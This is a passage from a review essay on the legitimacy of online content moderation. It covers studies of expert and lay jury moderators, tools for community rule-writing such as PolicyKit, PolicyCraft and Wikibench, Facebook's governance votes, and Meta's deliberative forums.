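In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans, chosen to match the national population, about panels that decide whether online content is "harmfully misleading." The survey took place in the summer of 2023. Because agreement with a decision has such a large effect on whether people see it as legitimate, they asked respondents to imagine that they disagreed with the panel. This follows Gibson's view that legitimacy matters most when people object to a ruling.

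Each participant rated 20 panels, which varied in who sat on them, how many members they had, whether members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and whether they discussed the content. Participants answered nearly the same five questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and each score is the average of the answers. The table gives the scores of panels without discussion. Its lay juries had three members and no test requirement.

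| Who decides | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Professional fact-checkers scored almost as high for legitimacy as subject experts, while lay juries scored between 0.56 and 1.02 points lower than the experts. A coin flip is a useful baseline because people have little reason to consider it legitimate, and the head of the company scored no higher than that. The score for a jury of three platform users was only about a quarter of the way from the coin flip's score to the experts', and the score for a politically balanced jury was 60 percent of the way.

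Better-designed lay juries scored about as well as experts. The best lay jury, a representative group of 30 people who had passed the test and discussed the content, scored 4.21, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.17 for three experts who did not confer. Discussion also raised the experts' score by 0.16, to about 4.33, so the best expert panel still scored slightly higher. When participants chose between two panels, however, this jury and a panel of experts who conferred each won roughly two-thirds of their comparisons.

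Survey participants considered juries of 30 more legitimate than juries of three, but juries of 3,000 no more legitimate than juries of 30. The survey tested no sizes between three and 30, so it doesn't show whether a jury of twelve would seem nearly as legitimate as one of 30. At five minutes per juror, a jury of twelve would take one hour of jurors' time per case, compared with two and a half hours for a jury of 30. Participants also preferred juries that discussed cases, though this doesn't show that discussion improves verdicts.

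People may like representative juries partly because they mistakenly believe these juries will protect everyone equally. In Chen and Lee's simulations where one moderator decided each comment, LGB respondents were as well protected as others only once they made up about 40 percent of the team, far more than their share of the population. People might think less of a representative jury after seeing whom it failed to protect, but Martel and colleagues showed participants no verdicts, so their study did not test this.

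Small surveys can also miss the people most likely to object. Only 3 percent of participants in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, about three people, were Black, so its average scores provide almost no evidence about whether Black users would accept a jury's decisions about racist abuse.

### Republicans, Democrats and experts

Republicans considered experts less legitimate than Democrats did, which fits their lower trust in fact-checkers and journalists. But when no panel had extra features, Republicans still rated panels of subject experts and fact-checkers above all other kinds, including lay juries.

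Republicans preferred a large lay jury with a test and discussion to experts who conferred, while Democrats preferred the experts. Independents rated the two almost equally, at 4.01 for the jury and 3.98 for the experts. A platform that wants support from all three groups therefore can't choose between experts and the best jury from the national average alone.

The knowledge test also generally raised Republicans' ratings of lay juries' legitimacy, although it had no detectable effect on their ratings of politically balanced juries. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans value knowledge but doubt the people who hold expert jobs. If that is right, training ordinary jurors might satisfy Republicans more than recruiting better-known experts. The survey predates Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would end its American fact-checking partnerships, and the argument over that decision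 may have changed opinions in either party.

### Two weeks of feeds

Respondents to the two surveys answered questions about panels whose verdicts were invented or unspecified. Micek and Solovey used real juries in their two-week test of moderated feeds, but the readers did not know about them. Of the 24 readers, 13 got feeds moderated by juries and 11 got feeds moderated by Reddit's appointed moderators.

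The choice of system made no significant difference to readers' political positions, their feelings toward the other party or their impressions of the posts. This is surprising because the feeds were quite different. The liberal juries removed 6 posts from a collection of 210, and the conservative juries removed 2. Reddit's moderators had removed 76 and 72 posts from the same two collections. Readers of the jury feeds therefore had about 50% more posts to read, and most of the extra posts were ones a Reddit moderator had rejected.

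Micek and Solovey excluded anything they considered clearly toxic before the juries began, so a lenient jury could do little damage. Several jurors complained that the cases were too easy. The rules also favored leaving posts up, because a jury that failed to agree within six minutes took no action. An equally lenient jury could do much more damage on a forum that regularly gets slurs and threats.

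One measure, social polarization, did differ significantly between the groups. It measures how unwilling people are to live near supporters of the other party, spend time with them or accept one as an in-law. On average, it fell slightly among readers of jury-moderated feeds and rose slightly among the others. But only three conservatives read the jury feeds, and their scores varied widely, so this is very weak evidence that juries reduce polarization.

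Since readers didn't know who had moderated their feeds, the study can't show whether they accepted juries as an authority. The jurors did know, and liberals and conservatives alike mostly considered the process fair. Conservative jurors were less inclined than liberal ones to call it a legitimate use of a platform's power, but only 30 jurors answered and the difference was not statistically significant. The conservative jurors had sat only with other conservatives and had removed almost nothing, so biased verdicts can't easily explain their doubts. Some of them objected in principle to anyone regulating online speech, an objection that choosing different jurors would not resolve.

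### TikTok in Indonesia and Pakistan

Agreement with the outcome also mattered most in an experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, reported in *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*. Participants considered decisions by algorithms, human moderators, government agencies or civil society organizations about morally, emotionally or politically charged content. Users could contest some of these decisions.

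Users in both Indonesia and Pakistan considered decisions more legitimate when they matched their own preferences, so agreement with the outcome matters to users outside the United States too. Who made the decision and whether users could contest it had little direct effect. The experiment did not include a jury of users, so it can't show how Indonesians or Pakistanis would rate one.

The right to contest a decision mattered in combination with the other two factors. Legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a decision that users could contest and agreed with. When they disagreed with an algorithm's contestable decision, legitimacy fell significantly. This result fits poorly with the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people accept bad news more easily when they have a chance to be heard. Perhaps the option to appeal makes a decision look provisional, which gives people who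 dislike it more reason to reject it. However, these users judged a description of a process, and actually winning an appeal might have a different effect.

Users may also see experts and juries differently in countries where they have other reasons to distrust authority. Liu's *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford doctoral thesis about TikTok in the same two countries, argues that governments there politicize moderation while TikTok presents it as apolitical, so nobody is clearly accountable for it. A jury might provide that accountability, or users might suspect the government of choosing its members.

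### Why the results differ

People who have served on juries tend to rate them highly, as Fan and Zhang's participants did. Pan and colleagues asked bystanders instead, because most users never take part in a moderation dispute. Jurors get to speak, and they see the others taking the task seriously. Bystanders have to imagine the jurors, and many assume they would be biased strangers.

A platform can't rely on jury service to win over its users, because few of them would serve. Sending 10,000 cases a day to juries of twelve would fill about 44 million seats a year, enough for about 4 percent of a billion users to serve once. The other 96 percent would judge the system by what they heard about juries and the verdicts they saw.

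The description of a jury also affects how people rate it. The gap between experts and a jury of platform users was 8 percent of the scale's length in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, compared with 17 percent in the basic version used by Martel and colleagues. Jurors in Pan and colleagues' earlier study were trained, more numerous and able to talk to each other, all features that raised legitimacy in the later study. The studies differ in too many other ways for a precise comparison. Martel and colleagues also listed a panel's features in a table and showed participants one panel after another, which probably drew more attention to those features than users would normally give them. A removal notice that reads only "a jury reviewed your post" would leave out all of these details.

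Much of the evidence favoring experts comes from questions of fact. People have good reason to want a doctor to judge a claim about vaccines, and a test of news knowledge is relevant to judging a misleading headline. Neither qualification would help anyone decide whether "you people" was an attack on Muslims. Pan and colleagues included hate speech, but their main results combine it with misinformation and incitement. None of these studies tested a jury qualified by its familiarity with the group or forum in question.

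Whether users accept a decision also depends on the penalty. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) reports an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter. They considered punishment for illegal content fairer and more just on a platform with commercial moderators than on one moderated by users. They considered restorative measures, which aim to repair harm, fairer for legal content. Users may therefore accept a jury that asks for an apology over a rude comment but prefer that a company handle illegal content.

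### Compliance and trust over time

Someone who calls a jury legitimate in a survey may still ignore its verdict. In the surveys by Pan and colleagues and Martel and colleagues, participants judged decisions about other people's posts or about no particular post, and disagreeing had no consequences for them. Someone who has lost an account and its contacts may be less accepting. Obedience doesn't prove acceptance either. The people whom Weibo's juries judged harshly used fewer offensive terms for a while, but perhaps only because they feared another penalty.

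Martel and colleagues suggest checking how often people complain after a panel rules against them and whether they post misleading content again. A platform could send the same cases to a jury and a company reviewer, select those in which both wanted to remove the post, and choose at random which verdict to mention in the removal notice. Both notices would be true, and the posts in the two groups would be similar, so any later difference in behavior would probably come from people's reactions to who had decided.

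Such a trial would have to be much larger than the studies so far. If 20 percent of people broke the rules again within a month of a reviewer's decision, and a jury reduced that to 18 percent, the platform would need about 6,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With juries of twelve spending five minutes on each case, the 12,000 cases would take at least 12,000 hours of jurors' time, and more for the cases in which the jury and the reviewer disagreed. That would be a lot for a university to organize, but a platform that already sends 10,000 cases a day to juries could complete them in little more than a day.

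Trust also depends on experience, and a single survey can't show how it changes over time. Pan and colleagues cite Gibson's suggestion that people learn to regard courts as legitimate over time. Users might similarly come to accept juries after reading well-reasoned verdicts, even ones they disliked. Repeated disagreement could have the opposite effect. Someone who disagrees with 30 percent of a jury's verdicts has a 97 percent chance of disagreeing with at least one of the first ten, but another user may disagree with nearly every verdict on the subject they care about most. To find out whether trust lasts, researchers would need to follow both kinds of user for months and ask about the jury after verdicts they welcomed and verdicts they opposed.

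## How can community members write their own moderation rules?

Most of the juries described so far applied rules a company had written. Members who write their own rules can decide what their forum is for, which jurors can't do by judging a single post. But they have to write rules for posts nobody has seen yet, and people who agree on a rule's wording may still disagree about what it forbids.

### Borrowed rules

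Many communities base their first rules on another community's. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 people who ran subreddits, fan wikis on the site Fandom, or servers in the Fediverse, a network of independent social media servers whose users can talk to one another. Few of these leaders had rules in mind when they started. Most looked for another community's rules to use as a template, and some Fediverse leaders copied a whole set and never changed it.

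Some leaders copied rules because they felt too inexperienced to write their own. For Fediverse leaders, copying the rules of mastodon.social, the largest server running the Mastodon software, was also a way to show other administrators that they took moderation seriously. Their reputation mattered because administrators can "defederate" from a server they think is badly run, which cuts off contact between the two servers' users. Rules could also set similar communities apart. One moderator of two question-and-answer subreddits kept the rules strict in one and loose in the other so that each would have its own kind of discussion.

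Kiene and colleagues call these reasons "relational," in contrast to "operational" reasons such as stopping spam. A forum's rules are therefore not a reliable record of its norms. Members may sincerely support a copied rule against harassment without having discussed what it covers, so we can infer little from the rule about how they would judge a comment like "You people ruin every thread you touch."

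Leaders usually changed their rules later in response to problems. As communities grew, they attracted spam and off-topic posts, so leaders added restrictions. Decline could lead to looser rules. When a television series ended and its subreddit went quiet, the moderators discussed allowing fan fiction and memes.

Members' influence over these changes varied. Fediverse administrators mostly decided alone, and one pointed out that they were paying for the server. On Fandom, a small group of administrators and moderators usually decided. Some subreddits polled their members. In one, where people trade goods by mail, members had voted in new leaders after the old ones failed to protect them from scams. One new leader said many polls on the rules ended close to 50–50. When that happened, the moderators asked again a month later. These accounts all come from leaders, who may remember more consultation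 than their members noticed.

### Longer rules on larger servers

Larger communities tend to have more rules, and those rules are harder to read. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers, which had from one user to more than two million. Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main subjects at every size, but the rules of larger servers covered a wider range of other subjects.

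A server with ten times as many users as another had, on average, 53 percent more words in its rules, 34 percent more rules and 23 percent more topics. A server with 10,000 users would therefore typically have about 2.3 times as much rule text as one with 100 (1.53 × 1.53). Readability also fell by 8.1 points with each tenfold increase in users, as measured on the Flesch scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the length of words and sentences. The number of connections to other servers made much less difference.

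The study compares servers of different sizes at one time, so it doesn't prove that a server's rules get longer as it grows. Servers with detailed rules might instead attract more users. Muralidharan and colleagues could recover earlier versions of the rules for only 60 servers. About four in five of those servers made no substantial change to their rules between October 2022 and January 2023, although many people were moving from Twitter to Mastodon at the time.

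Long rules may make sense for a large server, which has more kinds of dispute to settle, but they give newcomers more to read. The Flesch scale can't measure whether people understand a rule the same way, and a short, readable rule such as "No self-promotion" can cause more arguments than a long one.

### A vote written into the software

Most forum software lets administrators and moderators remove posts and gives other members no say. A forum could agree to remove comments only after a vote, but someone would have to choose the voters, count the votes and carry out the result by hand, and a busy moderator might skip these steps. *PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) presents software that automates such procedures. Members write a procedure as a short program, and the software applies it on Slack, Reddit or Discord.

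In one of the examples in the paper, a jury of three random members has to approve any new name for a Slack channel. A forum could adapt that program so that a moderator needs a jury's approval to remove a comment. It would have six parts:

1. *Filter* checks whether someone is trying to remove a comment. If not, the policy doesn't apply.
2. *Initialize* draws three members at random and records their names.
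3. *Check* counts the votes. Two votes for removal are enough, and the removal fails if two days pass without them.
4. *Notify* messages the jurors and asks them to discuss the case before voting. The software then repeats the check until there is a result.
5. *Pass* removes the comment.
6. *Fail* leaves the comment up and could send the moderator an explanation.

Writing out the procedure exposes choices that "we vote on removals" leaves open. PolicyKit reverses an action while a vote is pending, so the comment would stay up for up to two days. That may be acceptable for a rude remark, but not for someone's home address, so the filter would need an exception for urgent cases. The procedure also counts a missing vote as a vote to keep the comment. If each juror has a 70 percent chance of voting in time, a removal that all three support will fail 22 percent of the time.

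Members can test a procedure by leaving the last two parts empty, in which case the software logs what the outcome would have been but takes no action. Members can also change how they make rules. A new community on PolicyKit starts with a single policy that puts every change in governance to a majority vote. Members could use that vote to require a two-thirds majority for later changes.

PolicyKit gives an advantage to members who can program, because someone has to write the code for each procedure, and a forum's administrators can uninstall the software whenever they like. Zhang and colleagues left long-term trials with real communities to future work, so the paper shows that software can run these procedures, but not that communities govern themselves better with them. A procedure determines only who decides and how, so members still have to work out what their rules should say.

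### Arguing from cases

In case-based policy design, people write a rule by discussing concrete examples and revising the wording to fit them. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a website for this in *PolicyCraft*. A member who doubts a rule adds a case, a short description of something a person might do. The member labels the case by whether the current wording would allow it, disallow it or leave it ambiguous. Separately, the member votes on what *should* happen and gives a reason.

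Other members then vote, and they can see earlier votes only after casting their own. If the majority's vote conflicts with the label, the website shows an alert suggesting an edit to the rule. Anyone can edit the rule, but the website then prompts them to review the labels on all the related cases, because wording that fixes the rule for one case can make it wrong for another. After drafting, members vote on which rules to adopt.

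Keeping labels and votes separate helps members see whether they disagree about what a rule means or about the outcome they want. Clearer wording will help if two people want the same outcome but read the rule differently. When they read it the same way and want different outcomes, no rewording will satisfy both.

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft for three days in two university classes, where students wrote rules on using AI in their coursework. In each class, they randomly assigned students to either the full website or a version that let them propose, edit and discuss rules but had no tools for working with cases.

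| | Class 1, without case tools | Class 1, with case tools | Class 2, without case tools | Class 2, with case tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with strong support | 7 (23 percent) | 14 (74 percent) | 7 (37 percent) | 8 (73 percent) |
| Average entropy of votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

A rule had strong support if its votes in favor exceeded its votes against by more than half the number of students in the group. In a group of 20 where everyone voted, that would take at least 16 votes in favor. Entropy measures how divided the voters were. If a share *p* voted for a rule, its entropy is

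−[*p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)],

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. A vote of 18 to 1 has an entropy of 0.30. Unanimous rejection also scores 0, so low entropy shows agreement but not approval.

The percentages overstate the second class's result. Its two groups wrote almost the same number of strongly supported rules, eight and seven. They differed mainly in how many rules they wrote that lacked strong support, with three from the group with case tools and twelve from the other group. In the first class, however, the group with case tools wrote twice as many strongly supported rules as the other group.

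Students with the case tools found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. Of their new rules and edits, 32 percent addressed a case that someone else had raised, compared with 19 percent in the other groups. Both groups considered specific cases about equally often, so the website seems to have helped mainly by making the cases public.

Students from outside the classes rated the quality of the finished rules, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Some students thought the rules based on cases made it easier to tell what was allowed, while others thought they contained too much to keep track of. One instructor said some of these rules repeated each other and needed combining. Arguing from cases can therefore produce the long, detailed rules that are already common on large Mastodon servers.

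The experiment's effective sample is also smaller than the number of students, because only two groups used each version and students in a group influenced one another. One persuasive person could have affected many of the votes. Members of the research team taught both classes, and taking part counted toward students' grades. Volunteers on a forum might put in less effort.

### What counts as self-promotion?

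Kiene and colleagues interviewed an administrator who ran a Fediverse server for musicians in a large city. Local artists were promoting themselves so much that the administrator added a rule to control self-promotion, fearing the timeline would become a "clogged artery of promoters." Suppose a similar server has the rule "No self-promotion," and 20 members test it on three cases using PolicyCraft's method. The cases and votes are invented.

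| Case | What the rule would do | Members' votes |
|---|---|---|
| A regular who chats with people every day announces her own concert. | Disallow | 13 allow, 7 disallow |
| A member recommends a singer's new album without mentioning that he produced it. | Ambiguous | 6 allow, 14 disallow |
| Someone asks for a guitar teacher, and a teacher replies with her own rates. | Disallow | 12 allow, 8 disallow |

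All three cases would set off an alert. The members' reasons for their votes show why the rule fits so badly. Those who would allow the concert announcement say they know the singer and want to hear her play, while those against it worry that everyone else will start posting announcements too. In the album case, people object to the producer hiding his interest, not to the recommendation itself. The guitar teacher is plainly promoting herself, but she is responding to a request.

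The phrase "self-promotion" directs attention to who benefits from a post. These members care more about how many such posts there are, whether the author is honest and whether anyone wanted the information. They rewrite the rule:

*You may announce your own work once a week if you also join in other conversations. You may offer your services when someone asks. If you stand to gain from something you recommend, say so.*

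The new wording gives the result the majority wanted in all three cases. Then someone adds a fourth case, in which each of the server's 300 members announces something once a week. Nobody breaks the rule, but the timeline gets about 43 announcements a day. The rule limits each person's announcements but not the total, which was the administrator's original worry.

The real communities in the interviews offer some ways out. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one subreddit moved posts about the virus into a single thread. Another asked its members what to do about advertising from corporate blogs, and settled on keeping the posts but labeling them as advertising. The musicians choose a thread:

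*Announce your own work only in the weekly thread. You may offer your services anywhere if someone asks. If you stand to gain from something you recommend, say so.*

This version is slightly shorter than the previous one, so testing a rule on cases doesn't have to make it longer. It also accommodates the seven members who voted against the concert announcement, since they can ignore the thread. Their objections might have been harder to notice if the rule had already matched the majority's view. PolicyCraft's alerts compare the rule with the majority vote, so a rule that nine of the 20 members think is wrong would not trigger an alert. Someone would have to check the vote split on the website to see the disagreement.

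### Past decisions as precedents

The musicians will soon meet a case their new rule doesn't settle, such as a member whose every helpful answer ends with a link to his online shop. They could rewrite the rule again or compare the case with earlier ones, as courts do with precedents. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes how to make that comparison in three steps. Software finds past cases whose text resembles that of the new one. A person or a language model marks the ones that are similar in relevant ways. The outcomes of the marked cases then determine the decision.

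Chen and Zhang tried this with 35 members of three subreddits, who decided whether to keep or remove comments. They also tried it with 60 crowd workers, from two groups with different experiences of toxic content, who rated how toxic posts were. Participants used written rules or guidelines for some decisions and 15 past cases for others. The researchers then checked how often the results matched the decisions already on record for each group.

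In four of the five groups, precedents raised people's accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models that followed the same steps gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in those groups. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, neither people nor models improved significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that this subreddit's lenient attitude to ambiguous comments may explain the difference.

Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents, without having to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had improved accuracy, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. People could apparently recognize which cases were relevant but didn't always decide accordingly. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based decisions, so binding precedents are not best for every community.

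"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with earlier decisions, and the precedents came from the same records. The method will therefore reproduce a forum's mistakes along with its good judgments. If the moderators have always ignored hostility toward Muslims, decisions based on precedent will tend to ignore it too. A community that uses precedents needs a way to overturn them, perhaps by a vote like the one it uses to change a rule.

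The search for similar cases can also return the wrong ones. The software compares texts, so "You people ruin every thread you touch" might bring up near-identical insults between football fans. A moderator could reject those as irrelevant, but would have little guidance if the software found no case involving religion. Storing a description of the conversation with each case would help.

Kuo and colleagues suggest publishing short versions of the rules alongside the cases that members discussed. The musicians could keep their three sentences and add the concert, the album and the guitar teacher as examples. Newcomers would probably find these easier to understand than another paragraph of exceptions.

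### Labels that editors argue over

Members can also help set the standard for judging their community's moderation software. On Wikipedia, models flag edits that may have damaged an article, and volunteers called patrollers review them. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets editors decide the correct answers used to test these models.

An editor checking a change to an article can label it as damaging or not, judge whether its author meant well, and note how confident they are. Each edit also has a shared label, which is meant to reflect the editors' consensus. It starts as the first editor's answer, and anyone can change it or discuss it on a linked page. The tool never sets the shared label by majority vote, because Wikipedia's editors hold that polling is no substitute for discussion.

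The individual labels stay visible beside the shared one, which preserves the dissent that a majority label erases. The confidence ratings help explain why editors disagree. If they are unsure, the edit is probably ambiguous, but if they are all confident, they are more likely to have different standards.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labeled 757 edits. Early on, they disagreed about an edit that had added links to an article already full of them. Some thought it was damaging because it made the article harder to read, while others thought it was merely unhelpful. Like the musicians in the example, they discovered from a case that their rule didn't define its main term. They had been given only the question of whether an edit "causes damage to the article or not." After discussing the case, they wrote a better definition, under which editors compare the article before and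 after the edit, disregard any better edit the author could have made, and treat an edit that made no difference as not damaging.

Scoring against the editors' new labels reversed the ranking of two models. ORES, the older one, had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for Revert-Risk, the model meant to replace it. The developers' evaluation had favored Revert-Risk, but it used past reversals of edits as its labels, and editors reverse edits for many reasons besides damage. In one case, an editor removed vandalism, the vandal put it back, and Revert-Risk flagged the editor's change as the problem.

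Kuo and colleagues also asked five other editors to discuss and label 33 edits on which Wikibench's shared labels differed from those of an older system, in which one person labeled each edit. The group's conclusions tended to match Wikibench's labels. However, about 43 percent of the 757 edits had a label from only one editor, so their shared label was one person's opinion. Damaging edits were also overrepresented, and the participants wrote a notice warning others not to treat the collection as a typical sample of Wikipedia. One participant worried that less prominent editors would follow well-known ones because everyone's name was visible. A forum could reduce that pressure by hiding other people's labels until each member had submitted their own, as PolicyCraft does with votes.

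### Do posted rules change behavior?

Rules can guide only people who know about them. Muralidharan and colleagues cite earlier research in which educating users about the rules deterred troublemakers on Twitch and increased compliance and positive participation on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that people are less likely to break the rules again if they get an explanation when a moderator removes their post.

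Some of this evidence may be misleading, because moderators who post and explain their rules may also be more attentive in other ways. A field experiment can separate the effect of the rules from that of attentive moderators by displaying the rules in randomly chosen discussions. Matias used one in 2019 to study the effect of posting rules in online science discussions.

Communities can also run such tests themselves. *CivilServant* (Matias and Mou, 2018) describes software that moderators and members can use to evaluate their own policies and repeat other communities' experiments. In two case studies on Reddit, communities led the experiments and discussed the results publicly afterward. The results influenced moderators' practices and the communities' policies, and other communities and platforms later repeated the tests. Public discussion is important because an experiment treats some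 members differently from others, and a community may decide that it doesn't want to be tested.

Small communities can't learn much from a single experiment. Suppose 10 percent of newcomers to the musicians' server break the self-promotion rule in their first post, and displaying the rule would reduce that to 7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the server would need about 1,350 newcomers who are shown the rule and another 1,350 who aren't. A server with 300 members might never get that many. Several servers could pool their results, but only if they used similar rules and counted violations in the same way. Communities' habit of copying each other's rules might make pooling easier.

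### Better rules or better forums?

These results do not establish that members who write their own rules end up with a better-moderated community. The students using PolicyCraft wrote rules that they liked and understood, but nobody measured whether the students followed them. Case Law Grounding brought decisions closer to earlier ones, and Wikibench produced labels for testing software. PolicyKit had no field trial.

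The skeptic is right about the gap in the evidence, although Wikibench comes closer to practical use than the others, since its labels gave Wikipedia's editors a reason to question replacing a model they relied on. Members may also deserve to help make the rules they live under even if behavior doesn't improve, but their participation doesn't protect anyone from a bad rule. Members of a forum could discuss dozens of cases, understand each other perfectly and still agree to tolerate abuse of people outside the group.

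Counting violations before and after a community rewrites its rules would not show whether members behaved differently. Suppose the musicians' server gets 100 promotional posts a month, all of which break the rule "No self-promotion." If the new rule allows 70 of them, violations will fall by 70 percent without anyone changing their behavior.

A better test would use measures that don't depend on the wording of the rule. Researchers could recruit several dozen forums that want to revise their rules and randomly assign each one to revise them using cases or in the usual way. Six months later, they could ask members of each forum which recent moderation decisions were mistakes. They could also check how often two moderators of the same forum disagreed about a post, and how many newcomers stayed. They would also need to survey people who had left, because a forum can reach agreement on its rules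 by driving out everyone who objects.

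## Can a random sample of users set rules for a whole platform?

The members of a musicians' server can decide what counts as self-promotion there, but some rules cover everyone on a platform. The platform in the "you people" case, for example, might have to decide whether its ban on attacks over religion includes comments whose target is clear only from the thread. The decision would apply to both the football fans and the interfaith group, along with perhaps a billion people who share no forum, language or law. No single community can write that rule for all of them. If the company doesn't want to write it alone, it can invite every user to vote, or it can pick a few hundred users at random and ask them to study the question. Meta has tried versions of both, starting with votes when the company was still called Facebook.

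### Three votes on Facebook

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three votes on the documents that governed the site. Each result would bind the company only if 30 percent of users took part.

In April 2009, Facebook users voted on whether to keep the site's old governing documents or adopt new ones. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported more than 600,000 votes, well short of the 60 million needed for a binding result. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) put turnout at 0.32 percent, with about three-quarters of voters choosing the new documents. Facebook adopted them anyway, an easy decision because voters had backed its own proposal. In June 2012, 342,632 of about 900 million members voted on another set of changes, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored*.

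The last vote, in December 2012, was partly on Facebook's proposal to abolish such votes. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, reported the result in a company statement, *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012). Of 668,872 voters, 589,141 (88 percent) voted to keep the existing policies. Turnout was just under 0.07 percent, and the result would have bound the company only if turnout had been about 450 times higher. Facebook adopted the changes and ended the votes.

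Frazier (2024), in *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*, calls Facebook's voting system "dupe process." A proposed change needed only 7,000 comments to trigger a vote, so users seemed to have power, but the turnout rule made it nearly impossible for them to use it. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that researchers had already called the 2009 vote "democracy theatre." The criticism of the turnout rule seems fair, because 300 million people would have had to take an interest in two policy documents within a week.

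Removing the threshold would have created a different problem, because a small organized campaign could then have decided the vote. A campaign that mobilized 0.1 percent of a billion users would have a million votes, more than the total cast in December 2012. If the company instead drew 100 users by lot, the same campaign would have only about a 10 percent chance of getting even one member selected.

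### Ovadya's platform assembly

In the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), the technologist Aviv Ovadya proposed platform assemblies, in which a randomly selected, representative group of users deliberates on a platform-wide policy. Ovadya adapted the idea from the citizens' assemblies that governments have convened on divisive questions, such as abortion in Ireland. The paper's main example is political advertising on Facebook in the United States.

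1. The company sets a mandate. It poses a fixed question, such as which political ads to allow and how advertisers may target them, and pays an independent organization a lump sum to run the assembly. It also commits itself in advance to a way of treating the answer.
2. The organizer invites every user in the country, and possibly nonusers whom the policy affects, to join a pool. It draws about 100 people by lot, balances the group to resemble the population, and pays members for their time.
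3. Members spend one to three weekends on briefings. Politicians, campaigners, academics and the platform's own staff argue for the policies they prefer, in hearings that the public can watch.
4. Members then deliberate for at least another weekend in small private groups, where trained facilitators help them draft and amend proposals.
5. The assembly votes on each proposal and passes its recommendations to the company.
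6. The company responds. It might have promised to carry out anything with more than 70 percent support, to explain in detail why it was rejecting anything with more than 50 percent, or both.

Ovadya estimates that all this could take less than three months.

To balance the group, the organizer draws from different parts of the pool at different rates. If 7,000 men and 3,000 women volunteer, it can draw 50 of each, which gives each woman more than twice as high a chance of selection as each man. But the organizer can't balance a trait it hasn't recorded. If people who are angry about political ads volunteer more often, they will be overrepresented among both the men and the women.

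Chance also matters in a group of 100. If 45 percent of all users would support a proposal after the same weekends of study, a random hundred would still give it a majority about 13 percent of the time. They would almost never give it 70 percent, so the higher threshold is a sensible condition for binding the company. As with juries, a random draw can miss small minorities. Unless the organizer reserves a seat for it, a religious group that makes up 1 percent of users has a 37 percent chance of getting none.

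### A pilot on climate posts

Meta began in 2022 with one type of content: posts that mislead people about climate change without making a claim fact-checkers could disprove. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy, ran three online assemblies on these posts for the company. Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation* reports 257 participants from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States.

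After three days of briefings and discussion, participants in the three assemblies chose among four options for misleading posts: inform users about them, reduce their spread, prohibit them or do nothing. All three assemblies favored informing users. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would stifle discussion. But the organizers had not told them how well each option was likely to work, so they may have picked the one that sounded fairest. Some participants also had trouble telling misleading posts from false ones.

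Meta told the consultancy that it had applied the lessons to several existing efforts to inform users, including its Climate Science Center and a new tool for attaching climate information to comments. It is hard to tell which of these Meta would have dropped without the pilot.

### Six thousand people on virtual harassment

Meta's main trial, in December 2022, was about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, the company's term for virtual-reality spaces where people meet. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports that more than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, speaking 23 languages. Meta now puts the number at 6,488. The sample represented the world's social media users, with China as the main exception. The central question was how far a platform's owner should police members-only spaces, which people join by choice and where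 they may expect privacy.

The forum was a deliberative poll, a method political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, according to Democracy Technologies. Participants fill in a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer the questionnaire again. Software chaired the groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, explain that this design is meant to let a group run its own conversation without depending on a human moderator.

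Unlike members of Ovadya's assembly, participants in a deliberative poll don't write the proposals. The agenda consisted of 56 prepared proposals, each with arguments for and against. Participants could raise other ideas in conversation but couldn't put them to a vote.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video capture | 59 percent | 71 percent |
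| *Where bullying or harassment is repeated:* | | |
| Notify users when they enter the space | 76 percent | 85 percent |
| Make creators take a moderation course | 67 percent | 78 percent |
| Make the space less visible | 53 percent | 63 percent |
| Stop creators from earning money from it | 49 percent | 54 percent |
| Stop creators from inviting more people | 43 percent | 49 percent |
| Ban creators from making more such spaces | 38 percent | 45 percent |
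| Remove the space | 39 percent | 43 percent |

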